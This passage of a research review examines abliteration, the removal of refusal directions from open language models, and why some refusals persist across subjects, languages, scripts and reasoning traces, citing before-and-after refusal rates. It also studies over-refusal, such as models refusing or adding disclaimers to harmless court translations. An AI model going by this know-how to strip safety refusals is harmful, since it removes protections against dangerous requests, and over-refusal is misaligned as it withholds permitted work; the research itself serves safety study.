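| Missing information | Indeterminate requests | 45 | 49 | 28 |
| Mistaken caution (as labelled) | XSTest | 4 | 30 | 6 |

After abliteration, the models mostly stopped refusing harmful requests, but they still refused roughly 30% to 50% of prompts in the four sets on lack of ability and missing information. Llama and Qwen had lower refusal rates for incomplete requests. The clearest exception among harmful requests is Llama, which still refused 43% of CoCoNot's safety prompts, about the same rate as in the non-safety sets. The benchmark's wording could again be part of the reason.

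Only the Gemma column compares the same model before and after abliteration. Llama and Qwen may never have refused some of these prompts, so a low figure for them may not be caused by abliteration. On Gemma, refusals in the four non-safety sets fell from 100% to an average of 42%, so removing a direction derived from harmful requests ended more than half of the refusals unrelated to harm.

Joad and colleagues also report that the edit brought mistaken refusals close to zero. But Gemma had already answered the harmless prompts in this test before the edit, so the result is weak evidence about refusals of the bed-bug kind. Elsewhere in the paper, they compared harmless prompts that a model refused with harmless prompts that it answered. The resulting direction had a cosine similarity of only about 0.10 with the usual harmful-versus-harmless direction, which suggests that the model may represent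 mistaken refusals quite differently from refusals of harmful requests.

### Two safety directions with opposite results

A second test in the same paper seems to contradict the first. Joad and colleagues pooled prompts from all 11 sets and measured how many refusals ended when they removed one direction. Removing the direction from general harmful requests ended refusal for only 12.5% of the prompts on Qwen, 14.1% on Llama and 1.8% (four of 227) on Gemma. Removing a direction described as drawn from all 11 sets ended refusal for 87.1%, 69.5% and 81.1%, respectively. Joad and colleagues present this contrast as evidence that different refusals share a common core.

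The appendices instead attribute the 87.1% on Qwen to a direction built from WildGuardMix prompts alone. The 69.5% and 81.1% come from the best of five attempts with another recipe, which draws on the various sets but keeps only short questions that the model had refused in clear terms. Directions built from equal samples of all 11 sets flipped an average of 35.0% of prompts on Qwen, 37.9% on Llama and 45.8% on Gemma over five attempts. On Qwen, single attempts ranged from 16.8% to 63.8%. So mixing the sets helped much less than the headline figures suggest.

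The appendices also suggest why a safety direction nearly ended harmful-request refusals in the first test and hardly affected them in the second. The researchers built two directions from the same benchmark, each using 32 harmful and 32 harmless prompts. They chose the prompts for one by the benchmark's refusal labels, and for the other by whether the tested model had refused or answered them. On Gemma, the label-based direction flipped 95.7% of the harm-related refusals in the pool, while the direction based on the model's responses flipped 2.5%. The first test left about 5% of such refusals on Gemma, so it probably used a direction like the label-based one.

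If Joad and colleagues had tested only the second direction, Gemma would have seemed almost completely resistant, as Gemma-4-31B did under Young's plain edit. Repeated samples were similar, so random variation is again an unlikely cause, and something systematic in the choice of prompts must matter. They do not identify what it is.

Even the most successful directions left a larger share of non-safety refusals than of safety refusals in place. On Gemma, the best direction flipped 96.9% of refusals in the harm-related sets and 40.6% in the sets on lack of ability and missing information. The figures were 92.4% and 75.7% on Qwen, and 78.9% and 52.2% on Llama. The Llama figures are less certain because they come from a pool of 256 prompts selected using a smaller Qwen model's refusals rather than Llama's own.

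In the pooled test on Gemma, removing the direction derived from unsupported requests flipped only 3.1% of the refusals about lack of ability and missing information. This does not support the idea that the missing refusals lie along the non-safety directions. A direction may separate two sets of prompts well yet have little to do with why the model refuses.

### A shared core with specific features

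Joad and colleagues attribute their results to a core of internal features shared by all refusals, plus features specific to particular kinds of refusal. They looked for these with sparse autoencoders, separate networks that represent each activation as a combination of a few features out of many thousands. For each of 11 sets of prompts, they ranked 16,384 features by how much more often each was active on refused prompts than on answered ones. Depending on the layer, between 878 and 893 features ranked in the top 1,000 for all 11 sets.

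This overlap is less impressive than it looks. *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* (Khindkar and Povarova, 2026) used a similar autoencoder on the same model, and only about 91 of that autoencoder's features are active at a time. A list of 1,000 may therefore contain hundreds of features that hardly distinguish refused prompts from answered ones. If the ranking broke ties in the same way each time, those features would appear in every list.

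The steering results are better evidence for a core. Adding a direction made from just ten top features of any one set made the models refuse more, while random features had a much weaker effect. But here too, the 11 ordinary directions behave most alike at high strength, where the models refuse almost everything. At a moderate strength, the direction from incomplete requests made Gemma refuse 47% of harmless prompts, compared with 100% for the direction from hate speech.

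Son, Kim and colleagues wrote matched prompts for *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) to avoid differences in subject and wording. In one pattern, the user asks for the phone number of a person who does not exist, which the model cannot know, or of a real person whose number is private. Each refused prompt has a near-identical partner that the model can properly answer. They used 213 groups of four prompts to find one direction for "don't know" refusals and another for safety refusals. Across six models, the cosine similarity between the two directions was 0.70 to 0.79 at the layer where they were closest.

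For the unmodified Gemma-2-9B, the figure was 0.71. On the same model, Joad and colleagues found a figure of only 0.30 between general harmful requests and unsupported ones. The two studies use different layers and categories, but the gap is probably due in part to the first study's use of matched prompts. Unmatched prompts may therefore make refusals look more separate than they are.

Son and colleagues add that each direction has a component of 0.92 to 0.95 along a common direction halfway between them. This is not additional evidence. For any two vectors of length 1 with cosine c, the component along the halfway direction is

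√((1 + c) / 2),

which gives 0.92 for c = 0.71. Even two perpendicular directions would score 0.71.

In transfer tests, a simple classifier trained to separate refused from answered safety prompts was also 80 to 86% accurate at separating "don't know" prompts from the prompts they were paired with. In the other direction, accuracy was 58 to 63%, where guessing would give 50%. Son and colleagues conclude that a shared mechanism first determines whether the model refuses, and later layers determine the reason. If so, an edit aimed at safety refusals would also weaken other refusals without ending them, as happened to Gemma in Joad and colleagues' test. Son and colleagues' steering experiment does not test this prediction, because they only added directions to provoke refusals and did not remove any.

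Khindkar and Povarova found a sharper separation between harmful requests and questions about the model itself, such as requests to reveal its hidden instructions. The original Gemma refused all of both kinds. Suppressing features associated with harm cut refusals of harmful requests to 55% but left refusals of questions about the model at 100%. Suppressing the features associated with questions about the model cut refusals of those questions to 35% and refusals of harmful requests only to 95%.

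The second half of this result is weaker than it appears. A judge found that the model disclosed little more about itself than before, because many of its outright refusals had turned into deflections. The tests used at most 20 prompts of each kind. The researchers also intervened at only one layer, so the 55% may also reflect a mild intervention. Still, the pattern is hard to explain by one mechanism that treats all refusals alike.

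The models probably have a partly shared refusal mechanism and some parts that respond only to certain kinds of request. Those specific parts would not provide the redundancy that matters for abliteration. For example, a mechanism that makes a model decline to draw portraits is a backup for refusing to explain a poison only if it also activates when the user asks about the poison. None of these experiments tests whether mechanisms overlap in this way.

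### "I cannot see images"

Some of the refusals that remain may be correct. A text-only model is right to say that it cannot see images, and removing refusal directions does not enable it to process them. If the edited model stopped saying so, it could only invent the picture's contents, so a refusal rate of zero on unsupported requests would be a fault. The same applies to a request with its key part missing, where a sensible assistant asks for that part.

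The judge adds to this problem by counting some of these good answers as refusals. Joad and colleagues compared WildGuard with three human annotators on 450 XSTest responses. It matched the annotators on 96.3% of the responses on which all three agreed, and matched the majority label on 89.5% of the full set. Many of the disputed responses asked for clarification or mentioned a limitation before giving partial help. In one, the user asked where to take a friend for dinner, the model asked what food the friend liked, and WildGuard labelled the answer a refusal. Such answers are rare in tests of harmful requests but are the right response to incomplete ones. The remaining refusal rates of 0.3 to 0.5 may therefore overstate how often the edited models declined.

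The wording of a refusal does not always show whether the model is unwilling or unable to help. When Joad and colleagues steered Gemma along the direction from humanising requests and asked it for help with a theft, it replied that it was an AI and not capable of stealing, which is a safety refusal worded as an inability. Refusals from models that accept images are even harder to classify, since "I can't tell from this picture" may reflect either caution or poor evidence in the image.

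*When Visual Evidence Is Insufficient* (2026) separates safety refusals from refusals over missing evidence by asking harmless questions that the picture cannot answer. If a model that has been given an instruction about harmful requests declines such a question on safety grounds, the paper counts this as spillover from the instruction rather than recognition that the evidence is missing. It also estimates its refusal direction from harmless visual questions, some answered and some declined, so harmfulness does not affect the estimate.

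If an abliterated text model declines to describe all pictures, including harmless ones, these are ability refusals and should not count towards its residual refusal. If it declines only when the picture would be harmful, that is a safety refusal, whatever reason is stated in the reply.

### Refusal by subject in edited Gemma 4 models

Refusals of harmful requests survive editing much better on some subjects than on others. Abliterlitics is an open-source project that examines edited models. Its *Gemma 4 12B Unified* compares the original model with ten abliterated versions and two adapters, which are small sets of trained weights that modify the model when loaded alongside it. Its *Gemma 4 E4B* covers a smaller model from the same family. Both used a language model as judge and the 400 prompts of the benchmark HarmBench, which has no category for national politics.

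The table shows the percentage of prompts the models did not comply with. The 12B figures cover the 10 abliterated versions, and the E4B figures cover 19, three of which had further fine-tuning. Ranges are in brackets.

| Subject | Prompts | Original 12B | Edited 12B, median | Edited E4B, median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harassment | 25 | 100 | 46 (4–76) | 20 (0–68) |
| Illegal activity | 65 | 95 | 34 (2–82) | 12 (0–74) |
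| Chemical and biological | 56 | 100 | 18 (0–82) | 13 (0–89) |
| Other harmful content | 22 | 100 | 14 (5–64) | 9 (0–64) |
| Misinformation | 65 | 72 | 6 (3–26) | 2 (0–12) |
| Cybercrime | 67 | 90 | 3 (0–24) | 3 (0–55) |
| Copyright | 100 | 44 | 47 (23–76) | 0 (0–3) |

Apart from copyright, the ranking of request categories by how persistent refusals are is similar in the two models. Refusals on harassment, illegal activity and chemical or biological subjects tend to persist, while those on misinformation and cybercrime nearly always disappear. This similarity is informative even though some versions of the smaller model are near-copies of each other and the two tests handled the models' written reasoning differently.

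A single refusal signal, as in the toy model, could produce this order. The original 12B model refused every prompt on harassment and chemical or biological subjects, but only 90% on cybercrime and 72% on misinformation. The signal would probably be further above the refusal threshold for the subjects the model always refused, so an edit that weakened the signal would bring it below the threshold for the other subjects first. Nobody measured the signal in these models, so this is a guess.

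The refusals that remain depend heavily on the edit. One abliterated 12B version still refused 82% of prompts in both the chemical and biological category and the illegal activity category, but only 24% of those on cybercrime. Another version of the same original model complied with all 56 chemical and biological prompts.

A model damaged by abliteration can also seem to be refusing a subject when it is actually unable to write about it. On the smaller Gemma, three heavily edited versions complied with only 11 to 27% of the chemical and biological prompts, which Abliterlitics attributes to an inability to write coherent chemistry. That is plausible because all three also did much worse than the original on other tests, though nobody tested their chemistry separately. It can't explain the refusals of the 12B version that refused 82%, because that version scored close to the original on tests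 of knowledge and reasoning.

The copyright row measures refusal only in part, if at all. To comply, a model has to reproduce protected text, such as song lyrics, and the judge on the 12B test counted failed attempts to recall it as refusals. A failure to remove refusals would not easily explain why six of the ten edited versions complied with fewer copyright requests than the original did. The original smaller model complied with all 100 requests, probably because the judge in that test accepted much looser attempts.

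One 12B version gave no final answer to 80 prompts, but the judge counted only 41 of its responses as refusals. The judge must therefore have counted at least 39 empty answers as compliance, based on the reasoning that came before them.

### An edit aimed at cybersecurity

In *Not All Refusals Are Equal*, Hadetskyi, Pasquini and Sorokin (2026) tried to remove only refusals about cybersecurity, to make a model for authorised security testing. They estimated the refusal direction from harmful and legitimate cybersecurity requests. They edited 24 open models, from 0.6 billion to about a trillion parameters, and measured refusals by keyword on 360 benchmark prompts. The table shows the average fall in refusals for each subject under their heaviest edit, and the refusal rates for the trillion-parameter Kimi K2, on which the selective edit worked best.

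| Subject | Average fall, 24 models (points) | Kimi K2, before and after (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Misinformation | 22.3 | 98 → 74 |
| Cybercrime | 15.5 | 88 → 51 |
| Harassment | 14.0 | 88 → 74 |
| Chemical and biological | 13.3 | 100 → 88 |
| Illegal activity | 12.3 | 91 → 85 |
| Copyright | 8.2 | 50 → 40 |

Although the edit targeted cybersecurity, refusals on misinformation fell further. As in the Gemma comparison, refusals fell most on misinformation and cybercrime, and illegal activity was among the subjects where they fell least. The order is therefore not limited to one model family. It does not hold for every edit, though, since Young's direction-based edits left many refusals on malicious code in the newer large Gemma. Copyright is again hard to interpret, because the model refused only half of such requests before the edit, so refusals could not fall as far.

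On Kimi K2, the results depended heavily on the test prompts. With a set that Hadetskyi and colleagues wrote, refusals on cybersecurity fell from 100% to 7%, rather than to 51%. They observed that their edited models refused more as requests became less similar to those used to estimate the direction. The 51% is therefore not evidence of a second safeguard against cybercrime, because a narrow edit can leave half of the refusals on its own subject when the test covers a wider range of requests than the edit did.

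In the researchers' own test, the edited Kimi K2 still refused all 16 requests for explicit content, 88% of those for misinformation, 75% of those about violence, 56% of those about illegal goods and 44% of those about violations of privacy. It had refused all of these requests before the edit.

The similarity between refusal directions for different subjects helps explain the spillover. Hadetskyi and colleagues computed a direction for each subject in five models. The directions for illegal goods and violence had an average cosine similarity of 0.94, so an edit could hardly remove one and keep the other. The cybersecurity direction was the most distinct, but it still had cosine similarities of 0.56 to 0.70 with the others.

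*RepIt* (2025), which also tried to isolate single subjects, found that a direction built only from other harmful subjects could suppress refusals on the target subject at least as well as the target's own direction. Most of the suppression seems to come from what the subjects have in common, and a selective edit has to separate this shared part from the smaller part specific to one subject.

### Models that seemed resistant

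Refusal rates hardly changed in some of the 24 models. Mistral-Large's did not fall, and Qwen3-14B's fell by 1.4 points, compared with 38.9 for the smaller Qwen3-8B. Hadetskyi and colleagues note that other tools can remove refusals from models on which their edit had little effect, though these tools do so across all subjects at once. Their edit also had little effect on Mistral Small, while Young's best edit of a closely related release left a refusal rate of only 4.0%.

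These refusals may remain because the selective estimate failed, as Petrov's estimates did with topic-matched prompts. Other edits remove this model's refusals easily, which would fit that explanation, but Hadetskyi and colleagues did not test it.

They regard safety training as the best predictor of how a model responds to abliteration. Models trained by direct preference optimisation lost the most refusal, with a median fall of about 30 points. But training methods largely coincide with developers. All the models trained by another method, GRPO, are Alibaba's Qwen3 models, and they include both the 14-billion-parameter model, which hardly changed, and the 8-billion-parameter one, which was easily edited. With so few independent cases, the data can't separate the effect of training from that of a developer's other choices.

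### Refusals that the original did not give

Editing a model can make it refuse requests it used to answer. After the cybersecurity edit, some of the 24 models refused copyright requests more often. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) reports a larger change in OLMo-3. Removing the refusal direction at one layer raised the model's refusal rate on 100 harmful requests from 62% to 78%. It refused 33 requests it had previously answered and stopped refusing 17 others.

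The 17 new answers opened with agreement but then steered away from the request, so they were not full compliance. The 33 new refusals were coherent, so general damage to the model is an unlikely cause. The direction apparently influenced which requests this model refused, and removing it at one layer changed which ones were refused without eliminating refusals.

A total refusal rate doesn't show which refusals an edit removed or created. If an edit removes 20 refusals and creates 20 others, the rate stays the same. To say that a refusal has remained, researchers need to compare responses to the same prompts before and after the edit, as Young did.

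### Subjects spared on purpose

The edited Kimi K2 was meant to keep most refusals, as was one of the two adapters in the Gemma 12B comparison. The adapter's author, who publishes as Ilya626, trained it on the model's own answers, with an abliterated model as the teacher, rather than editing the weights directly. By the usual definition, this is fine-tuning and not abliteration.

With this adapter, the model complied with 24 of the 67 cybercrime prompts, up from 7. It still refused 54 of the 56 chemical and biological prompts, and every prompt about harassment and other harmful content. In a comment published with Abliterlitics' comparison, Ilya626 says he left several subjects out of the training prompts because he saw no useful application for them. He attributes the remaining refusals to this choice rather than to a limit of the method.

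These refusals show only that the training did not cover those subjects. The model's continued refusal of the 43 cybercrime prompts is harder to explain, since the adapter was meant to remove refusals on cybersecurity. Those prompts may fall outside the range of the adapter's training prompts, as seems to have happened with the edited Kimi K2.

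## Refusals across languages, scripts and national politics

Most of the test prompts described so far were in English. If a model had a separate refusal mechanism for each language, an edit based on English prompts would leave the others in place, and the remaining refusals would be a clear case of redundancy. A court that works in several languages provides one practical test of whether refusal is separate for each language.

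### Criminal-court texts in four languages

The Swiss Federal Supreme Court runs language models on its own machines to draft translations and summaries. Its criminal cases describe violent and sexual offences in detail, and the models sometimes refuse to process them or add warnings. *Measuring & Mitigating Over-Alignment for LLMs in Multilingual Criminal Law Courts* (Wuhrmann, Stein and colleagues, 2026) describes a test built from 100 passages of public rulings, the most severe of 648 candidates. The originals are in German or French, and a language model with weak safeguards translated them so that each passage exists in German, French, Italian and English. Varying the task, the output language and the language of the instruction gave 5,200 prompts, and each model received every prompt three times.

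Three other language models classified each answer, and the majority label counted. Their labels agreed almost perfectly on refusals (a kappa of about 0.98) and fairly well on disclaimers (0.74 to 0.80). The table shows the percentage of answers in each class for the five unedited models.

| Original model | Refusals, summaries | Refusals, translations | Disclaimers, summaries | Disclaimers, translations |
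|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 7.2 | 6.4 | 3.7 | 9.4 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 14.7 | 7.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Apertus 70B | 0.0 | 0.2 | 10.5 | 8.1 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.0 | 0.2 | 8.2 | 26.5 |

GPT-OSS often refuses but never adds disclaimers, while Gemma almost never refuses but adds many disclaimers. Refusing and adding disclaimers therefore seem at least partly separate, so an edit that removes refusals may not remove disclaimers.

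The unedited models' refusal rates varied widely by language. Llama refused 13.6% of translations into French, 5.4% into English, 4.6% into Italian and 1.9% into German. GPT-OSS refused most often when translating into Italian (9.0%) and least often into English (4.4%). Both models refused more when the instruction was in the language of the passage than when it was in the output language. This comparison is more reliable than the one between output languages because it keeps the passage fixed.

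Wuhrmann and colleagues edited only Llama. Its refusals fell from 6.8% to zero and its disclaimers from 7.9% to 5.1%. The share of softened summaries, which omit or tone down explicit details, fell from 12.3% to 3.7%, although the judges agreed poorly on what counts as softening (a kappa of about 0.40). The researchers read some of the summaries themselves and found that the original model sometimes left out crucial details of an offence that the edited model included.

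There were no refusals in any of the four languages, including French. This is evidence against a separate refusal mechanism for French in this model. But it isn't a clean test of transfer from English, because the researchers chose the edit by its effect on 50 other court-type prompts that Llama had refused, and some of these may have been in French.

The remaining disclaimers are easier to explain, because the search for an edit minimised refusals, not disclaimers. The edited model also processes passages that the original refused, which are probably the most likely to prompt a disclaimer. The fall in disclaimers may be smaller than reported, since the original model's rates for the two tasks, 3.7% and 9.4%, average about 6.5% rather than 7.9%.

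### Why the same edit left many harmful requests unanswered

The court edit had much less effect on ordinary harmful requests. On HarmBench, the share of requests the model answered harmfully rose from 14.5% to only 55.5%. Wuhrmann and colleagues also report that refusals of XSTest's safe prompts fell from 3.6% to zero, but their table lists the change as 0.0, which would mean no fall.

A public abliterated version of the same Llama model reached 82.5% on HarmBench. The court edit failed on 44.5% of requests, and the public version gave harmful answers to at least 27 of those 44.5 percentage points. Those failures can therefore be explained without a mechanism that abliteration cannot affect.

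The choice of tuning prompts probably explains much of the gap. The search looked for an edit that ended refusals on the court prompts while changing the model as little as possible. The original Llama refused only about 7% of requests even when they involved the most severe court passages, so its refusal signal on these texts was probably close to the threshold. As in the toy model, an edit that only weakened the signal could bring these texts below the threshold but leave requests for help with a crime above it.

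The public version's remaining 17.5% may not all be refusals either. HarmBench counts only harmful answers as successes, so vague or incompetent answers count as failures, as do failed attempts to recall copyrighted text.

### Does an English refusal direction work in other languages?

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, translated 572 harmful test prompts from English into 13 other languages. They removed refusal directions from the activations of several models. Removing a single direction this way has the same effect as the corresponding weight edit. They call a language "safety-aligned" if the model reliably refuses harmful requests in it.

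Removing the refusal direction estimated from English prompts greatly increased compliance in every safety-aligned language. Removing a direction estimated from German, Chinese or Thai prompts raised compliance to around 90% or more in the other safety-aligned languages, on all three models tested. The directions for different languages were roughly parallel, so removing one removed most of the others.

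Yoruba was the exception among the 14 languages, because the models already complied with most harmful requests in it. On Gemma-2-9B, removing the English refusal direction raised compliance in Yoruba from 57% to 87%. Removing the German, Chinese or Thai direction instead raised it above 90%, so some of the remaining 13% non-compliance was probably due to an imprecise estimate of the direction. Translation may account for some of the rest, because the judge read the answers in English translation, and Yoruba prompts lost more meaning in round-trip translation than those in any other language checked.

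In *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?*, Ivanova (2026) extended the test to three more languages, using Qwen2.5-14B: Belarusian, which is closely related to Russian; Bashkir, a Turkic language spoken in Russia; and Tajik, which is close to Persian. The table shows the percentage of harmful requests the model complied with in each language.

| Direction removed | English | Belarusian | Bashkir | Tajik |
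|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original) | 4.9 | 24.7 | 87.9 | 92.0 |
| English | 99.8 | 99.8 | 97.7 | 99.1 |
| Belarusian | 93.2 | 95.5 | 89.5 | 96.5 |
| Bashkir | 5.9 | 43.9 | 72.2 | 84.6 |
| Tajik | 33.2 | 71.9 | 88.6 | 92.0 |

The original already complied with most requests in Bashkir and Tajik, which left little room for an increase. Ivanova therefore calculated how much of the available room each direction used:

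Δ = (compliance after − compliance before) / (100% − compliance before)

The English direction removed about four-fifths of the refusals on Bashkir, since (97.7 − 87.9) / (100 − 87.9) ≈ 0.81. The same calculation gives −1.30 for the Bashkir direction on Bashkir, because refusals rose from about 12% to 28%.

Removing the Tajik direction nearly tripled compliance in Belarusian (Δ = 0.63) and raised it from 4.9% to 33.2% in English. Removing the Bashkir direction had a much weaker effect. Ivanova concludes that neither direction has a reliable effect in any language, which is too strong for Tajik.

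These results look more like the effect of poorly estimated refusal directions than of separate refusal mechanisms. The model refuses few harmful requests in Bashkir, so the difference between its average activations on harmful and harmless Bashkir prompts may have little to do with refusal. If Bashkir refusals had their own mechanism, ablating the English direction should have left most of them in place, and it did not. The evidence comes from one model and from machine-translated prompts that no native speakers of the three languages checked.

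### Languages in which there was little refusal to remove

If a model hardly ever refused in a language before abliteration, a very low refusal rate afterward would be almost no evidence of the edit's effect. In *Minionese*, Ifebi, Kong and Mehrotra (2026) tested three unedited models on 385 harmful prompts in 18 languages. Llama-3.1-8B complied with about 8% of translated prompts in the five languages with the most training data, but with 97% in Zulu, 98% in Scottish Gaelic and 100% in Yoruba. Wang and colleagues had earlier found 82.9% compliance in Yoruba for the same model, using different prompts.

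A model that seldom refuses harmful prompts in a language may still recognise them as harmful. *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (2026) found that a direction estimated from high-resource languages still separated harmful from harmless prompts in several lower-resource languages in which the model seldom refused, although the activations had smaller components along it. One would expect this if the same signal exists in both groups of languages but often stays below the threshold for refusal in the lower-resource ones.

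*Minionese* also looked for further refusal directions by fitting five directions to each model's activations and measuring how well each one separated harmful from harmless prompts. On Qwen2.5-7B, the first direction had an average margin of 9.7 in English and 5.3 in the other languages. The second had a margin of −0.9 in the other languages, which means it pointed slightly the wrong way there. If the additional directions help to produce refusals in English, removing only the first could leave some refusals in English but few in the other languages.

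The researchers could not check this because they didn't remove any directions. On the larger Qwen2.5-14B, removing Ivanova's single English direction left refusals on only 0.2% of English prompts, so there were few remaining refusals that additional directions could account for.

Between them, Wang and colleagues and Ivanova tested refusal removal in 17 languages. *Minionese* includes Turkish, Indonesian, Hindi, Swahili, Zulu, Scottish Gaelic, Guaraní and Javanese, but neither removal study does. The removal studies also omit Portuguese, Bengali, Urdu and Vietnamese. They did not test prompts that mix languages or spell one language in another's script, although such prompts strongly affect refusal in unedited models. For example, Llama's compliance rose to 97% on Chinese prompts spelled in Latin letters.

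Future tests in these languages will need to check the quality of answers as well as count refusals, because an answer from a small edited model may contain no refusal and still be of little use. *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models* (2026) scored answers for correctness from 1 to 5. In low-resource languages, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model averaged 2.67 before ablation and 2.05 after it. The 70-billion-parameter model did not get worse (4.01 before and 4.15 after).

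### Taiwan in two Chinese scripts

Writers in Taiwan use traditional Chinese characters, and writers in mainland China use simplified ones. Software can convert a sentence from one script to the other without changing its content. In *Uncensored Is Not Unbiased*, Ko (2026) used this conversion to study Nemotron 3.5 Bolt from the American company NVIDIA, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next from Alibaba, and an abliterated version of each.

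The original Qwen refused 26 of 243 open questions. Of these refusals, 23 were among its 27 answers about the 1989 Tiananmen crackdown, and only a few concerned Taiwan. The edited Qwen refused none of the questions. Bolt refused once before the edit and never after it.

To measure the models' positions separately from their refusals, Ko asked them to answer yes or no to pairs of opposing statements. One statement in each pair agrees with the position of Taiwan's government, and the other with Beijing's. The score for a pair is

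d = P(yes to Taiwan's statement) − P(yes to Beijing's statement),

so it runs from −1 (Beijing's position) to +1 (Taiwan's). The table shows the averages over 16 pairs about sovereignty.

| Model | Traditional | Simplified | English | Traditional minus simplified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bolt, original | +0.58 | +0.05 | +0.57 | 0.53 |
| Bolt, edited | +0.61 | +0.11 | +0.62 | 0.51 |
| Qwen, original | −0.07 | −0.36 | −0.15 | 0.29 |
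| Qwen, edited | +0.20 | −0.15 | +0.20 | 0.35 |

The gap between the scripts hardly changed in Bolt and grew slightly in Qwen. All the models scored at least +0.92 in both scripts on similar statements about Japan, New Zealand and South Korea, so the gap isn't simply due to poor reading of simplified Chinese. Ko is a member of Taiwan's legislature and chose the reference positions from that standpoint. The before-and-after comparison doesn't depend on which side is right, because each original model and its edited version were tested on the same statements.

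Ko's method also separates a change of position from a greater tendency to say yes. After the edit, Bolt was more likely to agree with both sides. In traditional Chinese, over the sovereignty and 1989 pairs together, its average probability of saying yes rose from 0.62 to 0.71 for Taiwan's statements and from 0.09 to 0.12 for Beijing's. A single question about one side's position could have made this look like a political shift toward that side. In an earlier pilot, the edited Bolt had switched to "yes" when asked whether Taiwan is part of the People's Republic, and Ko suspected that refusal training had been hiding a pro-Beijing position. The results from the paired statements did not support that idea.

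In traditional Chinese, editing lowered Qwen's agreement with Beijing's statements from 0.59 to 0.33 and raised its score on the 1989 pairs from +0.09 to +0.52. But the edited model still gave a probability of 0.77 to 0.98, depending on script and language, that Taiwan is part of the People's Republic of China. The phrase "an inalienable part of China" or a close variant appeared in 166 of the original model's 243 open answers and in 115 of the edited model's. These answers are slanted, but they comply with the request, so they shouldn't count as residual refusals.

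The slant probably comes from what the models learned to say. In a sample of 740,000 Chinese web documents, Ko found that simplified-script texts mentioning Taiwan used Beijing's terms 3.7 times as often as traditional-script ones, though the sample isn't either model's training data. Ko also added a direction for the difference between the scripts to the edited Bolt's activations. Within the range that left the model working normally, this changed the scores by at most 0.03. By contrast, a four-sentence system prompt stating Taiwan's position raised the edited Qwen's sovereignty scores to between +0.93 and +0.97.

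One of Bolt's evasions remained after the edit. When Ko asked in Chinese whether it supported Taiwan's independence, the original and edited versions each replied, in four of six answers, only that they were language models trained by NVIDIA researchers. Neither version did so in English. Ko treats the sentence as a learned template and does not count it as a refusal, but it is a deflection by the broader definitions described earlier. The edit may also have been incomplete, since its maker reports that only about half of the intended removal took effect in 28 of the 100 altered matrices.

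### Do political refusals have a separate direction?

Ko's Qwen stopped refusing political questions after an edit that did not target politics. In other models, such an edit may leave some political refusals in place. *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* (2026) estimated one direction for politically sensitive questions about China and another for ordinary safety refusals, and found little overlap between them. After removal of the safety direction, 35% of 48 responses to political questions were still refusals, compared with none of 96 after removal of the political direction.

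This is good evidence that some political refusals don't depend on the direction that abliteration usually targets, but it isn't evidence of a backup for safety refusals. The 35% are better counted as refusals outside the edit's target, like those that remained after the cybersecurity edit. Removing the political direction also led to accurate answers in three of the four models tested, so at least those three contained the facts missing from their earlier responses.

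*Autoresearch*, a practitioner's blog post (Suiche, 2026), describes a broader but less formal test. Suiche asked eight models for examples of propaganda from each of 32 countries. An unedited DeepSeek model answered for every country except China, and an unedited American open model refused for several countries. When Suiche suppressed refusal by changing a model's activations as it ran, the model answered for all 32 countries. He therefore reports political refusals only in unedited models. Refusals did persist under his method on a general test, where the largest GLM-5.3 model complied with at most 12 of 32 requests.

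Some political refusals may come from the service running a model rather than from its weights. Suiche sent the same question to a closed model through two services. The model refused on its developer's service but gave a hedged, partial answer on another company's. The same problem could affect tests of open models run through an online service, but not tests run on a local copy.

His propaganda test records only whether a model answers, so a model that gave harsh examples for one country and flattering ones for another would still score 32 out of 32.

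## Refusals that return in reasoning, long answers and later turns

Most of the tests described so far scored a single answer that the model wrote without visible reasoning. Many current models write a long passage of reasoning before the answer that the user sees. An edited model could begin that passage by planning a helpful answer and end it by declining.

### Where the decision to refuse can be read

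If a model doesn't write out its reasoning, the decision to refuse or comply has to happen between the end of the prompt and the first words of the answer. In a reasoning model, it could happen right after the prompt, at any point during the reasoning, or at the switch from reasoning to answer.

*Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* examines four open models with 7 to 20 billion parameters. Two DeepSeek models and Qwen3-8B learned their reasoning by distillation, which means training on the output of a larger model. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B was also explicitly trained to reason about safety policies. For each of 2,446 harmful and borderline prompts, every model wrote five passages of reasoning, and then five answers following each passage. An automatic judge scored the answers by

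score = (1 − refusal) × (specificity + convincingness) / 2,

where refusal is 0 or 1 and the other two ratings run from 0 to 1. A refusal therefore always scores 0, and a detailed, convincing answer scores close to 1.

Each prompt had five reasoning passages, and answers that followed the same passage were much more alike than answers to the same prompt overall, so the reasoning did affect whether the models refused. In the DeepSeek model based on Llama, the average standard deviation of the scores was 0.212 over all the answers to a prompt and 0.108 over the answers that followed one passage. In GPT-OSS-20B, it fell from 0.045 to 0.003.

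Part of this fall comes from calculating the standard deviation within groups, whatever the cause of the variation. If one answer out of 25 scores 1 and the rest score 0, the standard deviation is 0.20 overall, but the average within the five groups is only 0.08. But this can't explain a fifteenfold drop. The effect is also clear on some individual prompts. On one, two of the DeepSeek model's five passages led to compliance in all ten repeats, and the other three led to refusal in all ten.

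To find where the outcome forms, the researchers took the 32 prompts for which the choice of passage mattered most, cut the passages off after each sentence, and had the model continue ten times from each cut. In the DeepSeek Llama model, the outcome was often fixed after the first sentence. Two opening sentences with nearly the same meaning could lead to average scores of 0.98 and 0.00, and the same openings had broadly similar effects in the other DeepSeek model, which has the same teacher model. In GPT-OSS-20B, the outcome formed gradually.

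*Refusal Falls off a Cliff* (2025) uses a probe, a simple classifier trained on a model's activations, to estimate at each token how strongly the model is heading towards refusal. In reasoning models that did poorly on safety tests, the estimate dropped abruptly at the last tokens of the reasoning. It dropped little or not at all in Phi and Qwen3-thinking, which are better at refusing. Even in unedited models like these, a strong refusal signal in the middle of the reasoning does not guarantee a refusal at the end.

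### What removing a refusal direction does

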